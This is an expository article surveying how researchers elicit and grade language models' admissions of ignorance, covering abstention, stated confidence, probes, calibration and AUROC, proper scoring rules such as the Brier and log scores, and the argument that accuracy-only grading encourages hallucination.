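# Eliciting and scoring language models' acknowledgement of ignorance

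## What counts as admitting ignorance

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one short chunk (a token) at a time. Chatbots built on these models answer factual questions fluently, and they can be just as fluent when the model lacks the fact. Researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Much of the work on this problem tries to get models to signal when they lack a fact, and then to grade how well they do it.

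In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the question of which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* to illustrate the rare facts on which they think reliability should be tested. The answer is KVOS-TV. Suppose one model replies, without expressing doubt, that the series premiered on KOMO-TV in Seattle, another replies "I don't know," and a third answers KVOS-TV but gives itself a 30% chance of being right.

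Of the three replies, only the KOMO-TV one admits no ignorance. "I don't know" misleads nobody but gives the user no answer to work from. The 30% answer happens to be correct and gives the user a lead to check, though most answers offered at 30% confidence should be wrong. It is hard to say which of these two is better, and which deserves more credit depends on the grader's rules.

### Ignorant relative to what

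The television question has an answer that some models don't know, so it makes little sense to call the question unknown without saying to which model. The benchmark in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels an answerable question "beyond the model" only when a particular model fails it. A question that is routine for one model can therefore test another's awareness of its limits.

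Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can also depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a model gets a fact right under three phrasings and wrong under a fourth. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) places a fact inside a model's knowledge boundary if at least one phrasing produces the right answer reliably enough, so this fact would count as known. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which it would not. There, a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly more than half the time on each of four questions, two of which reverse the order of the source text (for example, asking which band played at a venue when the text goes from the band to the venue). If the model replies "I don't know" to the fourth phrasing, it appears to understate its knowledge under the first definition, but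 the reply appears appropriate under the second.

How a study scores abstentions can matter as much as how it defines them. Calderon and colleagues sample eight replies to each question and divide the number of right answers by the total number of right and wrong answers, leaving out abstentions. A model that correctly answered "KVOS-TV" once and replied "I don't know" seven times would score 100% on that question. Abstentions were rare in their data, so this had little effect on their results, but it would make a model that abstained often look far more knowledgeable than it is.

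The meaning of an admission of ignorance also depends on whether the model can look things up. A model working from memory has only its parameters, the numbers set during training, while a model with a search engine can find the station without ever having stored it. Yona and colleagues treat these settings separately, and argue that a model with search still needs to be aware of its ignorance to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. "I don't know" may be the best reply a model can give from memory, but if the model has a working search tool, it may only mean that the model did not search.

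### The three signals

*Abstention* is a reply that declines to answer because the model does not know. Published definitions are often broader. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a large collection of test questions, counts any reply that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses uncertainty or adds caveats. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, also includes partial abstention, such as declining and then guessing anyway. The 30% reply could count as an abstention under these broader definitions, but it seems more useful to follow the narrow one and treat it as an answer with a number attached, because the number can then be graded.

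*Stated confidence* is the probability a model gives with its answer, in words or numbers, that the answer is correct. For P(True), researchers ask the model to propose an answer and then give the probability that it is true. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model gives the probability that it can answer the question before it has proposed any answer. A model might reasonably give a low P(IK) for the television question and then a higher P(True) after proposing "KVOS-TV".

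Uncertainty is harder to grade when it is expressed in words than when it is given as a number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The second answer is clearly a kind of hedge, but someone has to decide what probability, if any, it expresses.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a model's confidence should track. Yona and colleagues want a model's hedging to match how likely it is to give the same answer if asked again, a property they call faithful uncertainty. By that standard, a model that wrongly names KOMO-TV every time would be justified in sounding sure, but it would lose points on any score that compares confidence with the truth. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can fix.

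The user never sees the remaining signal. A model processes a question through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*, also called hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reads them at the last token of the prompt, where one small model yields 29 lists of 2,048 numbers, or about 59,000 numbers per question. It reads them there because the model has not yet written any of its reply, so the numbers cannot simply reflect an answer it has already given.

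Nobody can make sense of 59,000 numbers by eye, so researchers fit a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something from the activations. They run the model on a set of questions and note which ones it gets right. Then, for the activations *h* at one layer, they look for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

*w · h + b*

tends to come out high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. The expression just multiplies each activation by its weight and adds everything up, which is why people call the probe linear. The test is whether the same weights work on questions held back from the fitting. With thousands of weights and not many questions, a probe can easily latch on to accidents of the sample; the author of *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* squeezes each list down to 16 numbers before fitting anything.

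The term "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio, who in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used such classifiers to measure how well a linear boundary separates categories at each layer, without affecting the network's training. Because a probe is separate from the network, its success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it in choosing a reply.

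### Eliciting a signal and scoring it

Eliciting means getting a signal from a model, which includes wording the prompt, allowing the model to abstain, asking for a number and fitting a probe. Scoring means comparing that signal with the truth.

Ren and colleagues try three prompts that show why the difference between eliciting and scoring matters. The first forces the model to answer, the second lets it reply "I don't know", and the third also asks whether the problem lies in the question or in the model. A model that follows instructions will not abstain under the first prompt, however well it can detect its own limits, so the lack of abstentions reflects the prompt. A bad result can mean that the model has no usable signal, that the prompt didn't elicit it properly, or that the scoring formula rewards overstated confidence over honest reports. Eliciting and scoring overlap when the prompt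 tells the model how it will earn and lose points, because the scoring rule is then part of the prompt.

### Calibration and discrimination

A signal can be good in two different ways. Suppose three models answer the same ten questions, each gets six right, and they differ only in the confidence they state.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers at that confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
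| A | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 80% on five, 40% on five | 4 of 5, then 2 of 5 | Yes | 0.71 |
| C | 90% on six, 80% on four | 6 of 6, then 0 of 4 | No | 1.00 |

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. Model A, adapted from an example by Yona and colleagues, gives ten answers, each at 60% confidence, and six are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its stated confidence to separate the four wrong answers from the six right ones, because any confidence threshold would either keep all ten or discard them all.

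Model A lacks *discrimination*, the ability of a signal to separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Model B has some. The same 70% cutoff removes five of its answers, three wrong and two right, and leaves four right answers and one error. Model C separates its answers perfectly, but its numbers are badly off, since every answer it gives at 80% is wrong. A user who took the figures at face value and cut at 70% would remove nothing, while one who had learned from experience to cut at 85% would keep only right answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses two answers, one right and one wrong, to make the same point that confidence figures can discriminate without being accurate, or be accurate without discriminating.

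The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. For model A, every pair is a tie, which gives 12 out of 24, or 0.5, the same as guessing. For model C, the right answer has the higher score in all 24 pairs. For model B, the right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, which gives 17 out of 24, or about 0.71.

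AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all of model B's numbers would leave its AUROC unchanged but make its calibration much worse. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the confidence that models state is often on the wrong scale even when the order is informative. AUROC also lets researchers compare a probe's raw output, which need not be a probability, with a percentage that the model states in words.

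Abstentions don't fit this scheme well. A model that replies "I don't know" gives no answer to grade, so the only way to tell whether it would have been right is to ask again and require a guess.

### Four kinds of unanswered question

Tests of ignorance often pool questions that models fail for unrelated reasons.

The simplest case is a fact the model never learned. Its training text may have contained no sentence about KVOS-TV and the series, or the event may have happened after training ended. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), which classifies refusals, gives the example of an obscure historical fact that a researcher could find in a national archive but that was not in the training data. Search or more training data can help in this case.

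A model may instead have learned the fact and fail to recall it. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether the fact is stored, they give the model the passage in which it originally appeared, cut off just before the answer, and see whether the model supplies the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines full knowledge of an answer as scoring it above the incorrect candidates, whether or not the model ever produces it unprompted.

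Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supply the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue, much as hearing the first sound of a word can help a person recall it. They are cautious about what this proves because the cue itself gives information about the answer. If the cue for the television question were "KV", it would rule out most American stations before the model had recalled anything. Whether a fact counts as never learned or just out of reach therefore depends partly on the test. In either case, "I don't know" fairly describes what the model can produce, though for an unrecalled fact it understates what the model has stored.

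Other questions are themselves defective. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. A 10 kg dog needs 50 mg and a 30 kg dog needs 150 mg, so a model that can do the arithmetic still cannot answer without the weight, which the owner left out. A question can also rest on a false premise, as when someone asks why broadcasters cancelled *To Serve and Protect* before its first episode, when they did not. "I don't know" would be a poor response to either question. It would be more helpful to ask for the dog's weight in the first case and to correct the premise in the second.

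Finally, there are questions that nobody can answer, such as who will win an election ten years from now. Kirichenko and colleagues offer a handy test for telling these from the dog: more detail from the user would settle the dose, and no amount of detail would settle the election. The category is not fixed, since an open mathematical conjecture leaves it on the day someone proves or refutes it. (Whether the uncertainty lies in the world or in the model's knowledge is a further distinction, and it cuts across this one.)

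Published tests divide these cases differently. Ren and colleagues classify defective questions and questions nobody can answer as "data uncertainty", and answerable questions that the model fails as "model uncertainty". The second category combines unlearned facts, unrecalled facts and mathematics problems that are too hard for the model. Kirichenko and colleagues label in advance whether each question calls for abstention, so their set leans toward defective and unanswerable questions. It also includes questions whose answers changed after the models' training, which a search might settle. Yona and colleagues favour questions about obscure facts, which cover only unlearned and unrecalled facts, and marking answers right or wrong does not distinguish the two. A model could therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on another without being inconsistent.

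Safety refusals belong to none of the four. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, construct pairs of requests that differ in little except the reason to decline. A model asked for the phone number of a person who does not exist has no number to give, while a model asked for the number of a real private individual may decline whether or not it has the number. The two refusals can be worded almost identically, so a grader who only searches replies for "I can't help with that" would count an overcautious model's safety refusals as admissions of ignorance.

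The terms "abstention" and "refusal" do not clearly separate admitting ignorance from declining for other reasons. Wen and colleagues count human values as one of three grounds for abstention, alongside the query and the model's knowledge, so their survey includes safety refusals as abstentions. Von Recum and colleagues separate what a model cannot do from what it should not do, but they found that no set of categories places every refusal in just one category. Their example is a request for a graphic image sent to a text-only model, which cannot make the picture and whose policy would forbid it anyway.

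## How proper scoring rules reward a true report of confidence

A grader who has separated admissions of ignorance from other refusals must still decide how to score them and the confident answers. Weather forecasters faced this problem decades before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that a forecaster could end up "playing the system" by issuing whichever forecast should score best under the official marking scheme, since working that out is often easier than working out the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that gave forecasters no reason to do this.

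Brier proposed that forecasters state a probability of rain and receive a penalty equal to the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Brier tried the formula on ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster's average penalty was 0.095. Forecasting 30% every time would have averaged 0.21, and forecasting 20% every time would have averaged 0.22. (Brier's own figures are twice as large because the original formula also scores the probability of no rain.) The same formula can score a language model's stated probability that its answer is right.

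The logarithmic score is nearly as old. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Both scores are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. They are also *strictly* proper, because every other report has a worse expected score.

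*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that in 1956 McCarthy characterised all the proper rules for events with finitely many outcomes. Leonard Savage then made them a foundation for the theory of personal probability, in a paper published in December 1971, a month after his death. Sono (2006) discusses the paper's last section, on practical uses and difficulties, in a Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. Gneiting and Raftery's report, which became a journal article in 2007, extended the theory to forecasts of almost any quantity. They write scores as rewards to maximise, while most later work flips the sign and writes them as losses to minimise.

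### Why the honest number costs least

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right and states a confidence of *q*. With probability *p* the answer is right and the Brier score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the answer is wrong and the score is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second form comes from multiplying out the first and collecting terms. The model's report has no effect on p(1 − p), which is the expected penalty for not knowing for certain. The report only affects (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

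With p = 0.6, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.24. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.40, because the loss is 0 on the 60% of occasions when the model is right and 1 on the other 40%. This holds whether or not the model has beliefs in any deep sense. If a model gets 60 of 100 similar questions right and must attach one number to all of them, 60% gives the lowest average loss.

For the log score, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to *q* is

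−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q),

which is negative when *q* is below *p*, zero at q = p and positive above it. The lowest point is again the honest report.

Absolute error looks just as reasonable as a measure of how far a stated probability lies from the truth. It charges 1 − q for a right answer and *q* for a wrong one, so a 60% report costs 0.4 or 0.6. The expected loss is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q,

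a straight line in *q*. When *p* is above one half the line slopes down all the way to q = 1, and when *p* is below one half it is lowest at q = 0. A model that is 60% sure does best by claiming to be certain.

Expected losses for a model whose true chance of being right is 60%:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | **0.24** | **0.67** | 0.48 |
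| 80% | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | unlimited | **0.40** |

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an odder example of how absolute error can favour the wrong probabilities. Someone will draw one ball at random from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives every colour a probability of zero, and so expects no ball to be drawn, has a total error of only 1.

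The table also shows that the incentive is weak close to the truth. Reporting 65% instead of a true 60% would add only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. Because a proper score penalizes large exaggerations heavily but small ones hardly at all, it is poor at detecting whether a model rounds its confidence up a little. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes, where a single wrong answer given with total certainty outweighs any number of good ones.

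Savage's work explains where the infinitely many other proper scores come from. Plotted against *p*, the lowest achievable expected Brier loss, p(1 − p), forms an arch that rises from zero at both ends to 0.25 in the middle. Stating a number *q* fixes the model's loss if it is right and its loss if it is wrong, so its expected loss is a straight line in *p*. This line touches the arch at p = q and lies above it everywhere else, so the model minimizes its expected loss by reporting its true confidence. Any other arch that curves along its whole length gives another strictly proper score, and Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild conditions, every strictly proper score arises this way.

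### Abstaining as a bet at fixed odds

Often a model gives no number and simply answers or abstains. Say a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when

p > L/(1 + L).

That fraction is the threshold *t*. It is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points, and 90% for 9 points. With L = 3, a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average and should answer. A grader who wants a particular threshold can set the penalty to L = t/(1 − t).

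Papers use several scales for this rule, which can make identical rules look different. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected value of answering is *p* − *t*. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses a wording from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining.

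| Scale, with t = 75% | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty L = 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Wording that Moon uses | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Dividing the first row by four gives the second, and adding 0.75 to the second gives the third. Neither step changes which choice is better, but both change the scores, so averages on different scales can't be compared directly.

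Moon and Terven et al. both credit the underlying idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections in machine pattern recognition. A rejection means declining to classify an item. Chow's rule is to answer only when the probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections.

An abstention under this rule gives the grader very little information about how unsure the model is. At t = 75%, a model that is 5% sure and one that is 74% sure both abstain, so the grader cannot tell them apart. The grader also cannot distinguish 76% from 99%, since a model answers in both cases. Levinstein calls a rule like this merely proper, because an honest report gets the best possible expected score, but so does any other report on the same side of the threshold.

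Repeating the question at other thresholds gives a narrower range for the model's confidence. If a model follows the rule, answering at a threshold of 50% and abstaining at 75% shows that its confidence lies between the two. Repeated questions also allow a check that needs no access to the model's confidence. Moon points out that if a model's beliefs stay fixed, raising the threshold can never increase the share of questions it answers, and it can never answer a question at a high threshold after declining it at a lower one. A model that breaks either condition is not applying the rule to a stable probability. Meeting both conditions is weaker evidence, because a model could do so with probabilities unrelated to how often it is right.

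### Adding up the thresholds

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that a single method covers both proper scoring rules and simple choices between two actions. The method therefore applies both to stated confidence, which is graded with a curve, and to abstention, which is graded with a cut-off.

We can imagine one user for every threshold *t* from 0 to 1. Each user accepts the model's answer if its stated confidence *q* is at least *t*, and otherwise treats the reply as an abstention. The model loses 1 − *t* points when a user rejects a right answer and *t* points when a user accepts a wrong one. These penalties are exactly the points by which the model falls short of the best possible result on Terven and colleagues' scale.

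If the answer is right, the mistakes come from users whose thresholds are above *q*. Averaging their charges over the whole row gives

∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²/2.

If the answer is wrong, the mistakes come from users with thresholds up to *q*, and the average is

∫ from 0 to q of t dt = q²/2.

Both results are half the Brier score. A model that states 60% receives a penalty of 0.08 if it is right and 0.18 if it is wrong, while the corresponding Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The difference is only a matter of scale. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) doubles each penalty at the start and arrives at the full Brier score.

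Suppose the model's true chance of being right is 60% and it states 80%. Exaggerating changes the decisions only of users with thresholds between 60% and 80%, who now accept an answer that is not reliable enough for them. Users with lower thresholds would accept it anyway, and users with higher thresholds would reject it anyway. A user with threshold t in that range loses t − 0.6 on average, and adding up these losses across the range gives 0.02. This is half of the 0.04 that exaggerating adds to the Brier score, which rises from 0.24 to 0.28 in the Brier column above.

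The row of users need not count equally. Give the users at each threshold a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), and the charge for a right answer becomes

∫ from q to 1 of (1/t) dt = −ln q,

while the charge for a wrong answer becomes −ln(1 − q). That is the log score. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 99%, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that it grows without limit towards 0 and 1. So the choice between Brier and log is at bottom a choice about which users matter. The log score suits people who act only on near-certainties or who worry about remote possibilities, and the Brier score suits a population about which the grader knows nothing in particular.

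Levinstein concludes from this that the right score depends on the decisions someone expects to make with the probabilities. To anyone buying insurance, it matters a great deal whether the chance of a house burning down is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, so a score that resembles the log score near zero fits well. But the log score also penalizes the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which hardly anyone would act on. When someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella, differences in the middle of the range matter most.

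Graders can choose other weights. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024), written for models that predict patients' risks, proposes lopsided weights for cases where the doctor has some idea of the thresholds at which treatment decisions change. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which applies the theory to AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, a score stays strictly proper as long as every range of thresholds has some weight. An honest report is best under every such score, but these scores may rank two imperfect models differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes such differences as not uncommon.

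Abstentions can also be used to estimate a full proper score. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) considers a classifier whose confidence is hidden. A tester picks a threshold, learns only whether the confidence reaches it, and computes a penalty from that yes or no. If the thresholds are picked at random, the average penalty over many items is an unbiased estimate of the proper score, though a noisier one than the tester would get if the confidence were visible.

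When a language model abstains, the grader has no answer to check before applying the penalty of 1 − t. The scale with 1, 0 and −L avoids this problem because an abstention scores 0 whatever the model would have answered. The two versions encourage the same behaviour, because they differ only by an amount that depends on whether the withheld answer was right, and the decision to withhold it cannot affect that. But comparing a model that abstains with one that states its confidence on a single Brier-like scale still requires the missing answers.

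### Two qualities in one Brier score

Brier saw that his score depended both on whether a forecaster's percentages matched the observed frequencies and on how often the forecaster used percentages near 0 or 100. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) reviews several ways later writers split the score to separate these qualities.

The usual split starts by sorting answers into groups that share a stated confidence. Take a group where the model states *q* and a share *o* of the answers are right. By the same algebra as before, the group's average Brier score is

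(q − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is the group's calibration error. The second measures how mixed the group is, and it falls to zero when the answers in it are all right or all wrong. Averaged over groups, the mixing term equals the figure for the whole set of answers minus a bonus for separating good answers from bad. Writing *a* for the model's overall accuracy, the full score is

a(1 − a) + average of (q − o)² − average of (o − a)²,

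where larger groups count for more. The last average is the discrimination part. It is large when some of the model's groups are much more accurate than others.

The three models from the ten-question example, each with six right answers, all start from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24:

| Model | Calibration error | Discrimination bonus | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B: 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
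| C: 90% on the six right, 80% on the four wrong | 0.262 | 0.24 | 0.262 |

Model C earns the largest possible bonus but still has the worst score, because it is heavily penalised for stating 80% confidence in four wrong answers. Someone who noticed the pattern could easily correct for it by reading model C's "90%" as 100% and its "80%" as 0%, which would lower its Brier score to zero. No such relabelling would improve model A's score.

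A lower Brier score may therefore come from better calibration or from better separation of right answers from wrong ones. Terven and colleagues note this about their own experiments and report AUROC alongside the Brier score for that reason. The discrimination bonus differs from AUROC because it also depends on how far apart the groups' accuracies are. The split is exact only when every answer in a group has the same stated confidence. If a researcher pools all answers with stated confidence from 70% to 80%, the split omits some of the variation within that band.

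The leading term, a(1 − a), depends only on accuracy, so a model can score well without distinguishing any question from any other. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and says "95%" every time scores 0.0475, far better than model B. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores directly only when forecasters face exactly the same events, such as the same days' weather. Two language models don't quite meet this condition even on identical questions, because each predicts whether its own answer is right. A model could answer every question with nonsense, state 0% confidence and earn a perfect Brier score, so developers who train on such scores usually reward correctness as well.

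### Exams as a precedent

Examiners have long penalized people for wrong answers. A common version, which the American SAT used until 2016, takes off a quarter of a point for a wrong choice among five options. With L = 1/4, the threshold is 20%, the success rate of a blind guess, so the penalty only removes the expected gain from guessing blindly. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of being right and should still guess. An examiner who wants students to leave a question blank when their confidence is below 75% has to take off 3 points for a wrong answer.

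In one confidence-marking scheme, students attach a level of certainty to each answer. The lowest level earns 1 point if the answer is right and loses nothing if it is wrong, the middle level earns 2 or loses 2, and the highest earns 3 or loses 6. Students maximize their expected points by choosing the lowest level when their confidence is below about 67%, the middle level between 67% and 80%, and the highest above 80%. Their choice thus reveals which of these three bands their confidence falls in. This is more detail than an abstention gives, but less than a percentage would.

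Savage wanted pupils to spread probabilities over the options of a multiple-choice question and to be marked with a proper scoring rule. In the passages that Sono reproduces, Savage accepts that each question would take longer but expects the examiner to learn more from it. Savage's larger hope was educational, because ordinary tests, Savage thought, encourage people to talk as if they were certain when they are only fairly sure and to treat an opinion as worthless when it isn't strong, and both habits are recognisable in chatbots.

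The best-known objection is that the proofs above assume people try to maximise their expected points, when most people also care about how much their points might vary. *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2019) shows that as people grow more averse to risk, their best report moves away from their belief and towards the report that earns the same score whatever happens. Under the Brier score that report is 50%, and someone who cared only about the worst outcome would always give it.

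Suppose a student is paid 1 minus their Brier score, and the value they place on the payment grows as its square root, so each extra unit means less to them than the one before. If they are 80% sure of an answer, they do best by reporting about 74%. Answer-or-abstain marking has the same problem in a cruder form. Suppose two students are both 78% sure of an answer and the threshold is 75%. The bold one answers and gains a little on average, while the nervous one leaves a blank, so the marks partly measure willingness to take risks.

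Savage thought the distortion would be small on a test with many questions, and hoped that small or purely symbolic payments would avoid most of it elsewhere. Savage also worried about competition, because a student trying to win a single prize wants the best chance of the top score and may improve that chance by gambling, even if this lowers their expected score. A developer who cares only about first place on a leaderboard is in much the same position.

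Under the log score, a student who gives the right option a probability of zero loses infinitely many points. A writer at Decision Science News, recalling exams marked this way, wondered whether one such answer was enough to fail the exam. Savage's remedy was to forbid probabilities below about 1 in 1,000. In a 1971 experiment, Winkler treated any smaller probability as 0.001. This caps the loss at about 6.9, but it removes any reason to distinguish between probabilities below 0.001.

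Training that raises a language model's average score gives equal weight to a point gained and a point lost, so it builds in no aversion to risk. A model that just reads the scoring rule in its prompt is more like the student, and only an experiment can show whether its answers maximize its expected points. Savage doubted that ordinary people would understand a rule stated in logarithms, or even in squares, and suggested showing them a table of the points instead. A student who understood the table would still need a fair idea of their own chances of being right. Terven and colleagues say the same of their scoring rule for models, which provides an incentive but not the probability the model needs to apply it.

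## Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks for language models use none of these scoring rules. They report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, so "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that grading this way keeps models hallucinating. They combine a theorem about how models first learn with an observation about how people grade them, then propose a different way of grading. Their argument first appeared in a preprint in September 2025 and then in *Nature* the following April. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

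### Generating is harder than classifying

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which later stages, together called post-training, turn into a chatbot. The theorem is mainly about base models, and it generously assumes that the training text contains no errors.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with a task that looks easier, telling true statements from false ones. Half the statements in the test come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test without further training. The tester looks up the probability that the model would generate each statement, and counts the statement as accepted if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors.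 The theorem then says that

generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model departs from its training text.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model wrongly accepts one, it must generate that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. If wrongly rejected valid statements make up a share *m* of the test, they make up 2*m* of the training source, because valid statements fill only half the test. A model that matches its source will also put about 2*m* of its probability on statements below the cut-off. Each valid statement below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that 2*m* must fall on errors.

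If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no reason to favor any date and gives each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. If the right date is the only valid reply, then by the theorem the error rate is at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A blind guess among 365 dates would be wrong about as often.

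The term |V|/|E| is tiny here because there are many ways to be wrong. For a yes-or-no question it equals 1 and the bound becomes useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple choice. They apply that version to trigram models, an older kind of language model that predicted each word from the two before it. After "completely out of", such a model makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so if the two are equally common it must be wrong at least half the time. These errors occur because the model is too crude for the task, not because it is missing a fact.

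The other correction, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the cut-off with the total that the training source gives to the same statements. Kalai and colleagues call this a form of calibration, but it is much weaker than the calibration of stated confidence, since it involves only one comparison at one cut-off and doesn't require asking the model how sure it is. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never errs, but unless the training text consists largely of such replies, its δ is close to 1, so the theorem doesn't imply that it must err.

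Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises the log score of the training text. Suppose all the probabilities above the cut-off are multiplied by a factor *s* and everything is rescaled to add up to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ, so if δ were not zero, a small change in *s* would improve the score. No such improvement is possible for a model already at a minimum. In the birthday case, then, a proper scoring rule has worked as intended, because the model's even spread over 365 dates accurately represents its ignorance. The falsehood appears when software draws one date and prints it without the probability.

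### Facts seen once

The best-known consequence concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

This claim concerns the birthdays missing from the training data, not those seen once, which the model may well have memorised. The once-seen birthdays help estimate how many are missing. Alan Turing estimated that the chance of the next draw being something new is roughly the share of the sample that appears exactly once, so a high share of one-off birthdays suggests that many more are missing altogether. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training cannot depend on an answer the model never saw. The missing birthdays can therefore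 be treated as if they were chosen after training finished, so no classifier does better than a coin toss on them.

The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts three things from the 20%:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The next term depends on the number of training examples, *N*. With a million examples, it subtracts nearly 12 points, which leaves a bound of under 8% even if δ is zero. With a billion, it subtracts only half a point, and the bound is about 19%. The bound therefore approaches roughly 20% only for very large training sets. It can't be raised much further, because a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it sees and guesses evenly among the dates for the rest would err at very nearly the same rate.

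Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which left out prompts and abstentions. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by training simple word-pair models, small enough to control completely, on 10,000 film facts. The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%. That is half as steep as the headline result suggests, but miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it.

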